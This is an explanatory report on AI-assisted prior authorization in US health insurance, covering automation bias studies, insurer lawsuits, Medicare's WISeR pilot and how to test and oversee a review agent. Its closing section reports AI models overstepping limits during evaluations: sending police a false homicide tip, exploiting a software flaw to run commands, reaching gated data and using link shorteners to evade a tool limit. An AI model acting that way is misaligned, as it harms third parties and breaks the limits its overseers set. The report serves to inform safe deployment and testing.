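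The early stages also measure honest mistakes better than deliberate deception. A clinic that wants to cheat can send accurate requests while reviewing clinicians read every one, then add false letters once the reviewers check only a sample. A person should therefore decide any request where the deciding fact comes only from the clinic, at every stage, however good the agent's record looks.

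## Making human review catch errors

Suppose the agent overlooks the physiotherapist's discharge letter, as in the earlier example, and recommends denying the injection request. A clinician could sign the denial without noticing the mistake. The clinician's signature protects the patient only if the clinician has a way to find the letter and a reason to look for it.

Several ordinary conditions can prevent that:

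- The screen shows only the agent's summary, which reads well and gives no hint that a letter exists.
- The clinician has less than a minute for the case, and finding the letter would take five.
- The insurer ranks reviewers by cases closed per hour, so opening the chart hurts the clinician's ranking.
- The agent was right in the last 200 cases, and the clinician has stopped expecting errors.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Missing the discharge letter would be an error of omission, and telling reviewers to be sceptical of what they read does little to prevent it.

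### What sign-off laws leave open

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (2026) that laws requiring a clinician's sign-off leave out most of what would make it useful. He says no state physician-review law specifies how long a reviewer must spend, what the reviewer must read, whether the reviewer can disagree with the software without retaliation, or how anyone would find out. This is slightly too broad, since Washington's law lists things the reviewer must consider.

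The Medicare Advantage rule has a similar gap, because it doesn't define what counts as a review. CMS later clarified only that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision, and Schwarcz thinks a review lasting about a second might technically satisfy that requirement.

The gap is hard to close because a regulator cannot observe whether someone is thinking. Each thing it can observe has a weakness, as Schwarcz points out:

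| What a regulator could require | Why it may not work |
|---|---|
| A minimum review time | Reviewers can wait for the clock to run out |
| Access to the full file | Access doesn't show that anyone read it |
| Monitoring of how often reviewers overrule the software | A low rate fits both accurate software and a passive reviewer |
| Written documentation | Generative AI can write it |

Schwarcz proposes that courts treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human oversight as strong evidence of bad faith, and develop the standard case by case. He acknowledges that this would not help people in employer plans, because federal law blocks state bad-faith claims against those plans. He also grants that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, because they reject correct outputs. Mandatory review could therefore make some decisions less accurate. But most plans must have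 a clinician make medical denials anyway, so the practical problem is how to improve that review.

Insurers have not really answered the criticism. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* reports it alongside comments from two trade groups. The Alliance of Community Health Plans objected to the burden of differing state and federal rules, and AHIP asked for a consistent national approach. Neither group addressed how much review is enough, nor did Cigna's chief executive, who told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". Linda Ujifusa, a Rhode Island state senator, said insurers had opposed her bill to restrict AI in denials.

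### How clinicians respond to wrong AI advice

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that wrong AI advice can mislead clinicians, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

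*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* studied experienced and inexperienced clinicians who diagnosed autism with AI support. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* studied students and other participants who interpreted radiography images before and after seeing the AI's decision.

| Task | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
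| Six written cases | 84.9%, with error-free advice | 73.3%, with errors in three cases |
| Autism diagnosis | 62.5%, with correct advice | 40.0% |
| Radiography images | Participants' own first answers | 4.8 points lower overall, 9.6 points lower among students |

Only the radiography study compares wrong advice with no advice. The other two compare it with good advice, so part of the gap may be due to the physicians not getting that help. On the other hand, the first row averages all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, accuracy in them fell by about 23 points.

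Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

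Results were more reassuring in a randomised trial of AI support for lung pathology, where accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026). But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it had few chances to mislead anyone. Pathologists adopted its error and went wrong in 12 of those 120. By contrast, participants in a small study of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones (*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*).

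None of these experiments tested people who review coverage requests, and no known comparable experiment has. The concern is still common. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, who writes that wrongful denials may be occurring because people do not meaningfully review AI recommendations.

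Coverage reviewers might do better than the physicians in these studies, because comparing a letter with a written criterion is easier than diagnosing a patient, or worse, because they see many similar cases in a day. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, as it is when a summary leaves something out.

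### Lawsuits over mass and algorithm-led denials

The longest-running practice challenged in court did not involve AI. In July 2023, the Labor Department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers employer health plans. According to Healthcare Dive, the complaint alleged that UMR "simply denied" every claim for a urine drug test submitted between 2015 and 2018, and changed its policy only after finding that appeals had overturned 98% of the denials for tests from emergency rooms. The department also alleged that UMR wrongly denied emergency room claims.

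UMR agreed to a $20.25 million settlement and pledged not to use those protocols. A court approved the deal in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025). Because the case was settled rather than tried, the details above remain allegations.

Cigna's PxDx system flags claims in which the diagnosis code and the treatment code don't match. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had approved batches of these denials without opening patient files, as Schwarcz recounts. They reportedly approved more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In its formal answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", and a spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company's denial process "is not powered by AI".

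A federal judge dismissed some of the California claims in March 2025 but let parts of the case proceed, including the claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty. The judge pointed to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides asked to extend the deadline for the plaintiffs' class certification brief to 29 October in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

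UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs in a 2023 class action over elderly patients' care allege that the company used the prediction as a limit on coverage and disciplined staff who departed from it. Their widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from denials reversed on appeal, so it doesn't measure how often the tool's predictions are wrong overall.

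UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the surviving claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. The court left the tool's actual role to be argued later. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs must ask for class certification by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

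Neither the Cigna nor the UnitedHealth case has yet produced a finding on whether the alleged practices took place. But the Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. An insurer that tells members a physician makes the decisions should expect to have to prove it with similar records.

### How many reviewers the work needs

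Suppose an insurer has 300 cases a day that need a clinician, and a careful review takes six minutes. The reviews take 30 hours in total, so if each reviewer can do six hours of careful review a day, the insurer needs five reviewers. If it gives the job to one clinician with two hours to spare, that clinician has 24 seconds for each case.

| Reviewers available | Hours each | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
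| 5 | 6 | 6 minutes |
| 4, with one off sick | 6 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 2 | 6 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 24 seconds |

A clinician with two hours to review 300 cases has 24 seconds for each, enough to read a short summary and click a button. If a real review takes six minutes, the clinician could complete only 20 in that time and would sign the other 280 cases without doing one. At the speed ProPublica reported for Cigna, 1.2 seconds a case, all 300 would take six minutes.

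Letting ordinary code approve the clearest requests reduces the review load, but the requests that remain are the difficult ones and may take longer. If code approves 180 of the 300, and the remaining 120 take ten minutes each instead of six, the insurer needs 20 hours of review and four reviewers, only one fewer than before. At six minutes each, those 120 would take 12 hours and need two reviewers.

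The six-minute figure is an assumption. Before deciding how many cases to send to people, an insurer should replace it with a measured figure by timing a few dozen reviews in which the clinician opens every relevant source.

### Designing the review

#### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Seeing a recommendation biases the reviewer toward it, and agreeing takes less effort than overruling. For these reasons, Schwarcz considers reviewing an algorithm's decision a weaker safeguard than having a person judge the case before seeing that decision. The insurer can have the clinician read the coverage criterion and the source documents, and record whether the patient meets the criterion, before seeing the agent's recommendation.

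The evidence doesn't clearly show whether reviewers should make their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses both as a first and as a second opinion. Judging first also doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing the AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's incorrect one. In 29 others, the AI helped them correct a mistake.

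A recorded first judgement is still useful because it shows when the agent changed a clinician's mind. If recording one for every case takes too long, the insurer could do it for all likely denials and a random sample of the rest.

#### Source passages beside each claim

Showing the source beside each claim makes checking faster, but a source that only seems to support the claim can make an error more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and its cited sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

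Physicians more often gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small and rely on the physicians' own judgments of the sources, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

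In the injection case, a clinician could accept a letter confirming seven weeks of physiotherapy as proof without noticing that the treatment was for a shoulder. The screen should therefore show the body part treated, as well as the passage's date and author. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are a poor substitute. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations.

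#### Warnings on doubtful cases

Some of the best direct evidence is for warning reviewers about possible AI errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

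The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. For coverage review, the main worry is a green light on a summary that leaves something out, because automated checkers miss most omissions. An insurer could show only the warnings.

#### Caseload, reasons and authority

The remaining choices have much less evidence behind them and rest mostly on reasoning. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure made larger errors but did not accept wrong advice more often. No study here identifies a safe number of cases per day. At six minutes per case, a six-hour daily limit allows 60 cases. When a reviewer reaches the limit, the software should stop assigning cases and alert a manager. It should never deny the leftover cases because a deadline is close.

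Written reasons work better if the insurer asks for them with every decision, because agreeing with the agent becomes the easy choice when only overruling it requires an explanation. A useful reason includes the deciding fact and the document it came from, such as "nine sessions, 2 March to 22 April, discharge letter". The clinician should write it without a draft from the agent, because a model can write a plausible reason for either decision.

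Reviewers also need to be able to overrule the agent without penalty. The insurer should not base performance reviews or pay on how often reviewers agree with the agent, and it should avoid ranking them by speed. Managers can still question individual decisions, but they should question agreements as readily as overrides.

#### A second review of samples

A second clinician can reread a random sample of decided cases without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first clinician's decision. The sample must include cases where the first clinician agreed with the agent, because that group contains the errors both of them missed.

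A second review finds errors. A 2022 federal inspector general's report found that about 13% of sampled prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage met Medicare's coverage rules (cited in Patrick and Adamala, 2025, *Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions*). The report was not limited to denials involving AI. But a second review is slow, and two clinicians who read the same incomplete file can make the same mistake.

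### What a low override rate means

Insurers may point to a low override rate, the share of the agent's recommendations that reviewers overrule, as a sign that the agent is reliable. It may equally mean that the reviewers have stopped checking. In this invented example, two reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations from different agents and overrule ten:

| | Attentive reviewer, good agent | Inattentive reviewer, poor agent |
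|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 100 |
| Recommendations overruled | 10 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 90 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | 42 | 5 |

In ordinary work, the insurer sees only the second row, where the two reviewers look identical. It can tell them apart by mixing seeded errors, which are test cases with a known mistake, into the normal queue, because it then knows how many there were to catch.

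The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of the agent's error rate. If all the overrides are correct and the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the agent's error rate is the override rate divided by the catch rate. That is about 1.2% for the attentive reviewer (1% divided by 84%) and 10% for the inattentive one (1% divided by 10%). The second estimate is very uncertain, because catching 5 of 50 seeded errors is consistent with a true catch rate from about 3% to 22%, so the agent's error rate could be from about 5% to 30%. Even the low end is far above the 1% override rate.

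The Pakistan trials used planted errors in much the same way, which shows that the method can measure how people respond to wrong advice. It seems plausible, though unproven, that planting errors regularly also makes coverage reviewers more careful, since a reviewer who sees a mistake every day has more reason to look for one.

A case seeded with an error should use an invented patient, and the software must stop the decision before it reaches a clinic or a real record. The seeded errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as a missing discharge letter, a wrong date or another patient's scan. Some should lead to wrong approvals and others to wrong denials. Reviewers should know that the insurer seeds errors, but not which cases contain them.

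Adding six seeded test cases to 300 real cases a day would add 36 minutes of work a day. With five reviewers, collecting 50 results for each person would take about two months, so the insurer will learn the team's catch rate long before it can judge an individual. If most of the team misses the same kind of error, the likely cause is the screen or the caseload, and disciplining reviewers would mainly teach them to look for test cases.

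## Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization

Since 1 January 2026, CMS has piloted AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). The pilot requires prior authorization for a short list of services, including spinal steroid injections, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A technology company in each state reviews the requests. A lawsuit has since forced CMS to release many of its internal records, so outsiders can see far more of this workflow than of any private insurer's.

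### How the review works

The services in the pilot include injections, electrical nerve stimulators, a sleep apnoea device, skin substitutes for chronic wounds, and kyphoplasty, a surgery for spinal fractures. Most sources list 13 or 14 services. KFF estimated that the pilot would affect about 207,500 people in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

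The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes three options for clinics in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). A clinic can send its request to the technology company (the vendor) or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards it to the vendor. It can also treat the patient without requesting approval, but then the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The claims contractor must follow the vendor's decision in every case.

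If the vendor refuses a request, the clinic can resubmit it as often as it likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. It can formally appeal only after the claims contractor has denied a claim, so it apparently has to give the injection and bill for it, at the risk of not being paid, before it can appeal.

Under CMS's rules, the vendor's software can approve a request by itself, but "a human clinician with relevant clinical expertise" must review a denial (quoted by West in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*). Most state laws on AI in coverage review likewise allow automated approvals but require a clinician to review denials.

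#### What the AI does

The vendors have described their software only in general terms. Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, told KFF Health News that its system compares the clinic's records with the coverage criteria and gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval (KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). That figure excludes requests that Humata thinks the data doesn't support, so it isn't an overall approval rate, and it implies that about one in eight supported requests has to wait. Cohere Health, the Texas vendor, told the Texas Medical Association that it approves most online requests in real time.

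It is unclear whether any vendor uses an agent that chooses its own steps. An unnamed engineer told Think Global Health that the AI does little that older text-analysis software couldn't do and plays little or no part in coverage decisions. The engineer also said CMS employees make the final decisions, which conflicts with GAO's account. The pilot is therefore better evidence about AI-assisted workflows in general than about language models.

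### CMS's case for the pilot

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS chose services that it says "may be fraudulent, and wasteful, or of low-value" to patients, and that it cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US healthcare spending. Some of these services have a poor record. KFF Health News reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, which the HHS inspector general called a major fraud concern. Medicare's payment advisers have flagged kyphoplasty as overused.

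CMS also presents the pilot as protection for patients, since an unnecessary spinal procedure exposes them to risk without benefit. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said the purpose was "not to deny care" but to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS office in charge of the pilot, said it aims to "reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". He also acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse, so most of the clinics doing the extra paperwork have done nothing wrong.

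The savings may be modest at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the listed services, and that rising prices drove most of the growth. Prior authorization can reduce how often clinics use a product, but it doesn't directly affect the price. CMS's nationwide change to how it pays for skin substitutes may do more to control that spending than the pilot.

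### How the vendors get paid

CMS pays each vendor a share of the spending that its reviews avert, but it pays the claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. The vendors' share can be as much as 20%, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed in March 2026 to obtain CMS's records on the pilot.

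A vendor loses its payment for a case if the clinic wins on appeal. CMS also adjusts payments using quality scores, which measure how timely and accurate the vendor's decisions are. But the records show that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF. Suppose Medicare would have paid $1,000 for an injection and the vendor's share is 20%:

| What happens to the request | Vendor's payment |
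|---|---|
| The vendor approves it and Medicare pays the claim | $0 |
| The vendor denies it and the denial stands | $200 |
| The same, with a 10% cut for poor quality | $180 |
| The vendor denies it and the clinic wins on appeal | $0 |

A vendor could offset the full 10% cut if about 11% more denials of the same value stood. Losing payment on appeal is a stronger deterrent in principle, but it works only if clinics appeal, and in Medicare Advantage they or their patients appeal only about one denial in nine. Medicaid managed care plans are not allowed to reward their reviewers for denials. WISeR does reward the reviewing company for them, although the clinicians who work for the company may be on ordinary salaries.

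CMS relies on the clinician's review to prevent wrongful denials. But the vendor hires that clinician, sets the caseload, supplies the software, and earns nothing from an approval.

### What the released records show

EFF published about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September 2026 and more than 800 in October. CMS says vendors should answer within 72 hours, but its internal status reports from the pilot's first months show that vendors missed this deadline for a significant number of requests. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

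Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more than it approved. Clinics can resubmit refused requests, so the total may include some patients more than once. It also doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six vendors about their performance. Hanson describes the letters and the replies:

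| Vendor and state | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal missed a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to clinics or patients | Said it had joined about a month late, that the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review, and that it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
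| Virtix, Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its denial patterns raised questions | None in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer if the company missed the deadlines for a corrective action plan. The letters show that CMS noticed these problems within weeks and acted on them. The letters cover only the first three months, so they can't show whether the fixes lasted.

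Clinics reported that the delays harmed patients. In feedback on Innovaccer that EFF published, one respondent described patients crying in pain while waiting for approval of their procedures. In Washington, hospitals said that procedures that used to take about two weeks from request to completion now often took four to eight, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the pilot, released the data, which came from three hospital systems with 16 hospitals. Hospitals also said that some patients had turned to other forms of pain relief, including opioids, while waiting for injections.

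### The vendor that planned to approve everything

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software would not be ready. It had not fully tested the system, and it blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time to test with clinics. CMS kept to the start date. Innovaccer then said it would approve every request automatically until the missing parts were ready, calling this "the only path available".

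A workflow needs a rule for what happens when the part that judges medical necessity is missing or doesn't work. The vendor can approve every request, deny every request or hold them for a person to review. Denying everything would have broken the rule on clinician review, and holding the requests would have needed clinicians whom Innovaccer may not have had. Approving everything protected patients from unreviewed denials and averted no spending for which Innovaccer could be paid. But it also removed the check that CMS had hired the company to provide, so unnecessary injections would have been approved along with necessary ones.

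Automatic approval replaced the decision step, but the steps before and after it were also failing, so it didn't guarantee a quick answer. Clinics needed a portal to submit requests, and it was still not working on 5 February. They also needed the tracking number that Medicare uses to match an approval to a claim. One respondent in Ohio reported waiting more than a month and a half for a number while patients' surgeries were cancelled.

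The plan shows what Innovaccer intended. It is less clear how many requests the company approved this way, or for how long, though a status report from April 2026 still listed unfinished features.

### What the Texas approval figures mean

The pilot's most quoted statistic is that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% later. EFF's complaint and PYMNTS both attribute it to Washington Post Intelligence, a service of The Washington Post, and the complaint cites an article by Rebecca Adams from 17 March 2026. In the complaint, officials say that 62% were "initially approved" and that 84% are approved once a human reviews them, while PYMNTS writes that 62% receive approval "on the first submission", rising to 84% after physician review at Cohere.

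These wordings allow at least three readings. For every 100 requests, they would mean:

| Reading | Approved at first | Approved in the end | Refused in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software approves 62, and clinicians approve 22 of the other 38 | 62 | 84 | 16 |
| Cohere refuses 38, then approves 22 of them when the clinic resubmits or asks for a discussion | 62 | 84 | 16 |
| The software approves 62, and clinicians approve 84% of the other 38 | 62 | 94 | 6 |

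The first reading fits PYMNTS's wording best. If it is right, the 38 requests were waiting for a clinician and nobody had denied them. The complaint's inference that the AI systems "appear to be denying care" at high rates would be mistaken. Cohere's clinicians would also have approved 58% of the requests the software passed to them, which would suggest they were using their own judgement. On the second reading, more than a fifth of all requests were wrongly or prematurely refused at first, and the patients had to wait for another round of review.

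Critics compare the Texas figures with Medicare Advantage, where plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. But those plans review many kinds of care, whereas CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. A lower approval rate could therefore mean either that the pilot is working as CMS intended or that it is refusing necessary care.

### Whether the pilot reduced procedures

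Neprash and Barnett measured the pilot's effect on service use in a study published in *JAMA* on 26 October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with other states over the pilot's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises the results. Relative to other states, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other listed services by about 20%. The raw changes were:

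| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | Down 7% | Up 14% |
| All other services in the pilot | Down 22% | Down 4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but never did | Down 2% | Up 5% |

The services in the last row are a check on the method. If something else, such as a weak local economy, had reduced care in the pilot states, these services should have fallen too, but they showed no significant change. The pilot therefore probably caused most of the drop. The records also include patients without Medicare, whom the pilot doesn't cover, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

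The study only counts procedures, so it can't show whether the missing ones were unnecessary or whether patients gave up waiting for them. The effect also faded from the first quarter to the second, which may be because clinics learned what documents the vendors wanted or because patients had delayed injections in the spring. Vendors were furthest behind in the first months, so part of the early drop may reflect backlogs rather than decisions about medical necessity.

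A fall in procedures does not necessarily save money. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that one patient went to hospital for more expensive care before the authorization arrived. To judge whether a procedure would have been appropriate, researchers would have to read the records of patients who did not get it and track their outcomes.

The study also has nothing to compare the AI with. Prior authorization by fax and human reviewers might have reduced injections just as much.

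### Which failures came from the AI

Many of the pilot's problems had ordinary causes. In Arizona, according to PYMNTS, the tracking number often arrived days after Zyter had approved a procedure, and Medicare refused to pay as a result. In Washington, Virtix showed updates on a request only to the employee who had submitted it, so a request could stall when that person was away. Restricting access protects patient data, but Virtix could have given access to everyone at the clinic who handles authorizations.

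Doctors suspect that the AI caused some of the wrong denials. KFF Health News describes two. An Arizona doctor asked for an injection in a patient's neck, but the denial said the patient wasn't eligible for procedures in the mid-back. James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness as a reason to refuse kyphoplasty. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations.

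Both language models and tired people make errors like these when they summarise records. If CMS's rule was followed, a clinician reviewed both denials, so a person either made the mistake or failed to catch it. Automation bias could explain why a reviewer would miss it.

| Problem | Likely cause | What the records leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Late portal in Ohio | Unfinished software and a rushed schedule | Whether a few more months would have been enough |
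| Unpaid claims in Arizona | Poor connection between the vendor's and Medicare's systems | Little |
| 459 late letters in New Jersey | A backlog at the vendor | How much was due to staffing and how much to software |
| Denials that contradict the chart | Someone or something misread the record | Whether the AI, the clinician or both did |
| Virtix's high denial rate | Unknown | Whether the AI, the clinicians, the payment design or weak requests drove it |

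The payment design alone can't explain Virtix's denials, because all six vendors work under it and Cohere seems to have approved most of its requests. The design could still influence how a vendor sets up its software or judges a doubtful case. Nobody has published evidence that a vendor denied care in order to be paid.

Separating these causes would require records showing, for each denial, what the software recommended, which documents the clinician opened and what the clinician decided. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias or hallucinations. EFF's list of the documents released so far includes no such tests, but CMS is still producing records.

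### GAO's ruling and the fight in Congress

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims from the claims contractors to the vendors, all of them private companies. GAO did not find that software makes the decisions, and it wrote that the pilot's ultimate effect on coverage was still unclear.

GAO considered whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. HHS argued that its notice announcing the pilot was only guidance, that companies join voluntarily and that Medicare's coverage rules had not changed. GAO answered that clinics in the six states have little choice, and that a new decision maker using new technology under a different financial incentive could change which claims Medicare pays. GAO therefore treated the notice as a rule that Congress had a right to review.

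On 16 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal the pilot. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). But in June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

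As of 5 December 2026, the pilot continues in all six states. The stopgap law expires on 11 December, so opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

The pilot will run until the end of 2031 unless Congress or CMS intervenes. Sutton told KFF Health News that CMS was not considering changes to the list of services, but a CMS planning document from June 2025 includes cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the candidates for later years. Waiting even a few days for these services could do far more harm than waiting that long for a back injection.

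## Testing, monitoring and stopping the agent

Innovaccer joined Medicare's pilot with software it had not fully tested. An insurer deploying its own agent can usually choose the launch date, so it has time to test in stages:

| Stage | Cases | What the agent can do | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Synthetic patients | Use all its tools, in a copy of the system with no outside connections | Whether it opens, sends or changes things it shouldn't |
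| Past cases | Requests from earlier months | Read and recommend | How often it disagrees with independent clinicians |
| Silent run | Today's requests | Read and recommend, without the reviewers seeing the result | Whether it copes with current documents and normal volume |
| Launch | Today's requests | Recommend, with a clinician deciding every case | How well people and the agent work together |

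The isolated test can use the synthetic patients and markers described earlier. The insurer should add forged approvals and hidden instructions to some uploads, and disable some of the tools the agent needs. If the agent can't fetch the physiotherapy notes, it should report that and stop, not look for another way to get them. The insurer needs to check this before giving the agent access to real charts.

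### Keeping the test away from real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description.

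Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered what had happened 72 days later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some on US government websites. Claude models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

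An insurer's instructions would have gaps too. A test agent told not to approve, deny or edit anything could still fax a clinic for a real patient's notes. The test system should have no connection to the clinic portal, the fax server or the live claims database, and a dummy inbox should collect whatever the agent tries to send. The insurer should also search the test system for working passwords, and someone should read the logs during the test.

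### Running past cases without acting

In the next stage, the agent reviews requests the insurer has already decided, and its recommendations go only to a file. Each record has to look as it did on the day of the request, because the agent could infer the decision from a later appeal letter or the bill for the injection.

The insurer's old decisions are a poor standard for testing the agent, because repeating their mistakes would count as correct. A better standard is to have two clinicians judge each case from the source documents, without seeing the old decision, the agent's recommendation or each other's answers. A third clinician can settle disagreements. The insurer should then compare the agent's error rate with how often a single clinician's answer differs from the final one.

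Only a random sample of past cases gives an error rate for ordinary work. The insurer can add difficult cases, such as long scanned uploads and contradictory notes, but should count them separately. Past cases contain real PHI, so the field list, the gates and the vendor contract apply to this test too.

### What health-record benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks test agents in simulated record systems, though the ones below don't cover prior authorization. *MedAgentBench* (2025) has 300 clinician-written tasks, such as looking up a laboratory result or ordering a drug, and records for 100 patients. It tested 12 models then available and concluded that they were not yet highly reliable.

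*Medmarks* (2026) reports that a second version added calculation tools and a memory that gives the agent a new instruction after each failure. An insurer that improves its agent this way should test it on held-back cases it has never seen. Otherwise, the results may reflect the stored instructions rather than how well the agent handles new cases.

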